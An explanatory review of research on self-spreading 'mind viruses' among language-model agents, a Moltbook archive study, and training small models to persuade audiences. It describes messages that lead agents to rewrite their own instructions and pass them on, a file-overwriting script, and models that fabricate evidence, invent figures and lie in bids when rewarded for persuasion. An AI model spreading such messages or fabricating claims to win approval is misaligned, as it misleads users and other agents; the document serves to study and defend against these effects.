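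Many of the bred messages dwelt on consciousness and persistence, but this theme came mainly from the model that wrote them. It appeared in 99% of the successful messages and in 96% of new messages that the researchers had the same model write without selection. Removing this and similar themes did make the harmful messages spread less well on average, so the themes may help a little. Berger and Milkman similarly compared articles that made the "most emailed" list with articles that missed it.

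### Which agents resist

Newer and larger models tended to resist, with exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain as well, and it removed the message even when the researchers planted it in its own instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly but was somewhat susceptible when it started with blank instructions. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers worked mostly on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, partly because they were easier to infect, so the 50% figure is not typical of other models.

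Messages spread most easily to agents with no task and no defined character. Agents with coding work were less likely to pass a message on, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted strangers less.

The strongest protection was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to go along with them. It reduced the spread of the action messages almost to zero. The researchers then bred more than 150 new messages against Haiku agents that had this warning, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the message.

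The warning works far better than the accuracy reminders that researchers have tried on people, but it tells agents to be suspicious of any request to do something and pass the message on, whether or not the content is true. Every successful message in these experiments had to make such a request. An accurate security alert that asked agents to fix a fault and tell others would presumably also fail to spread, though the researchers did not test one. The warning would also not stop agents from repeating a false claim without being asked, as the persuaded agents did when they republished invented products.

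### Attempts on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses among archived Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. They removed crypto-token spam, which cut the archive from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. A keyword search for language about reposting, changing one's instructions and similar actions left about 35,000 posts. From these, a language model picked out roughly 2,000 real attempts at mind viruses, by about 400 authors. The researchers then searched for later posts that shared links, phrases or meaning with these attempts.

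In several clusters that looked like contagion, one agent or a few had written nearly all the posts. In the largest, which urged agents to post in a particular community, seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, posted in sync. A few other agents complied, but they stopped when the seven did, so the message had spread at most one step beyond those accounts.

The closest thing to an exception was Crustafarianism, a religion invented on the site. One agent drove most of that too, but other agents remained active in it for a while after that agent slowed down. People were also discussing Crustafarianism elsewhere online, so owners may have pointed their agents to it. Fewer than ten posts by other agents repeated its installation instructions.

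A keyword search finds only messages that openly ask to be spread, so it would have missed subtler ideas. But an experiment on a private copy of Moltbook supports the same conclusion. Even after extensive selection, no message spread by persuasion beyond the first agent it infected. Agents were more suspicious there, and those that did repost a message blended it with other posts they had read. The researchers had some success only when they added a conventional script that overwrote the agent's files, which is closer to an ordinary computer virus. They conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk.

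### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write messages that a simulated audience would prefer. The models had three tasks: a sales pitch for a product on Amazon, a campaign speech based on a candidate's biography, and a social media post about a news article. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using a short biography for each, often of a film character. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

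The researchers measured the gain by having the audience choose between messages from the trained and untrained models, so 50% means no improvement. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the last pair comes from a single trained model. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the election pair combines Llama's votes with Qwen's disinformation. All results in the table use text feedback. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which audience members were described only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area.

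| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages flagged, before and after | Change | Change with second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
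| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% | −29% | −3% |

The percentages look large partly because the starting points are low. Each task had 1,024 test items, so the 189% rise is from 17 posts containing disinformation before training to about 49 after. That is still a clear increase. The 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches amounts to about three more pitches and is very weak evidence of a change. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those runs it flagged the same share before and after training.

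El and Zou defined disinformation narrowly. In the election and social media tasks, GPT-4o judged whether the text contained numbers or statistics that were missing from the source. A post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article had said at least 78 counted. A correct figure from another source would also count, but an invented quotation would not. In the sales task, GPT-4o judged whether the pitch encouraged or excused unfair or deceptive conduct, which is a different question from whether it matched the product description. El and Zou checked 20 examples of each question by hand, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 for each of these three measures.

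The results also don't show that falsehoods won over the audience. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's deceptive pitches rose by 57%, but its win rate hardly changed. Llama won more social media contests while inventing fewer numbers. El and Zou themselves report that election disinformation did not change on average with the second audience. Training on audience preference may make a model less faithful to its source as a side effect, without the audience noticing or rewarding the errors.

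El and Zou tested one trained model's sales pitches on people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). Their significance test assumes the choices were independent, but 38 people made all 925 about only 49 products, so the evidence is weaker than it seems. El and Zou also note that real audiences know things a simulated one doesn't and may punish invented facts.

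### Training for persuasion, with the evidence on file

The closest independent test gives stronger support. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and any factual claim not on the list counted as a fabrication. The only substantial reward depended on how far the prosecutor raised a simulated juror's reported probability of conviction.

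When the juror started at 10%, the smaller model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained on. One weakness is that the same Qwen model played the juror and identified the fabrications.

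Fabrication and logical argument were both among the tactics most strongly associated with a persuaded juror. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could favor whichever was easier to learn. When the researchers added a penalty for each type of misleading or coercive tactic, the models used less than half as many of these tactics, but their persuasiveness improved by only about 27%, compared with roughly 75% without the penalty. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts.

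Wei and colleagues also tried teaching the models to recognise their own fabrications. The models became nearly perfect at this but kept using misleading tactics about as often as before. Pennycook and colleagues found that some people share fewer falsehoods once they think about accuracy, but for these models, recognising falsehoods made little difference as long as the reward didn't depend on accuracy.

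Two other studies reached different results on how easily such pressure produces lies. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts and rewrote their strategies after a round of bidding. An auditor that could see each bidder's real abilities counted the false claims. When the rules allowed deception, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its strategy, and its bids contained more lies. But agents had lied in at least 80% of sessions before revising their strategies and without permission to deceive, and the client could not check their claims. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in how often a model deceived after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Rewarding business results moved the rate by two points, and rewarding honesty moved it two points the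 other way. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps and used different incentives, so their result and this one can both be right.

### Who decides what counts as success

In the breeding stage of *Mind Viruses*, the researchers chose the ideas, the scores, and whether an idea had to survive. In the long chains, the receiving agents determined which messages spread by passing them on or failing to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the simulated audience supplied the preferences, and the developer chose to train on them. That audience didn't pass messages on, so El and Zou measured how much it liked a message when choosing between two, which is related to transmissibility but not the same.

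The difference affects what goes wrong and who can fix it. A developer who trains a model on engagement can add a penalty for invented facts, though this lowers engagement somewhat. In a chain of agents with different owners, no one controls the score, so the only options left are to change what the agents accept, as the warning does, or to limit what they can write into their own instructions.

One proposal is for laboratories to test which ideas spread among their models before releasing the models. Testers would set up realistic groups of agents, such as businesses, research teams or copies of social networks, have a few agents introduce ideas, and track how far each one spreads. If falsehoods or antisocial ideas spread, the testers would treat the model as unsafe to release. An independent organisation could also run the tests.

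The chain experiment already supplies much of the method. To measure accuracy, the test would also need true claims to compare with the false ones, and the experiment with invented products had no true claims. Without them, a model that never passes anything on would get a perfect score. The test would also have to check what the last agent in the chain believes, as well as whether the message arrived.
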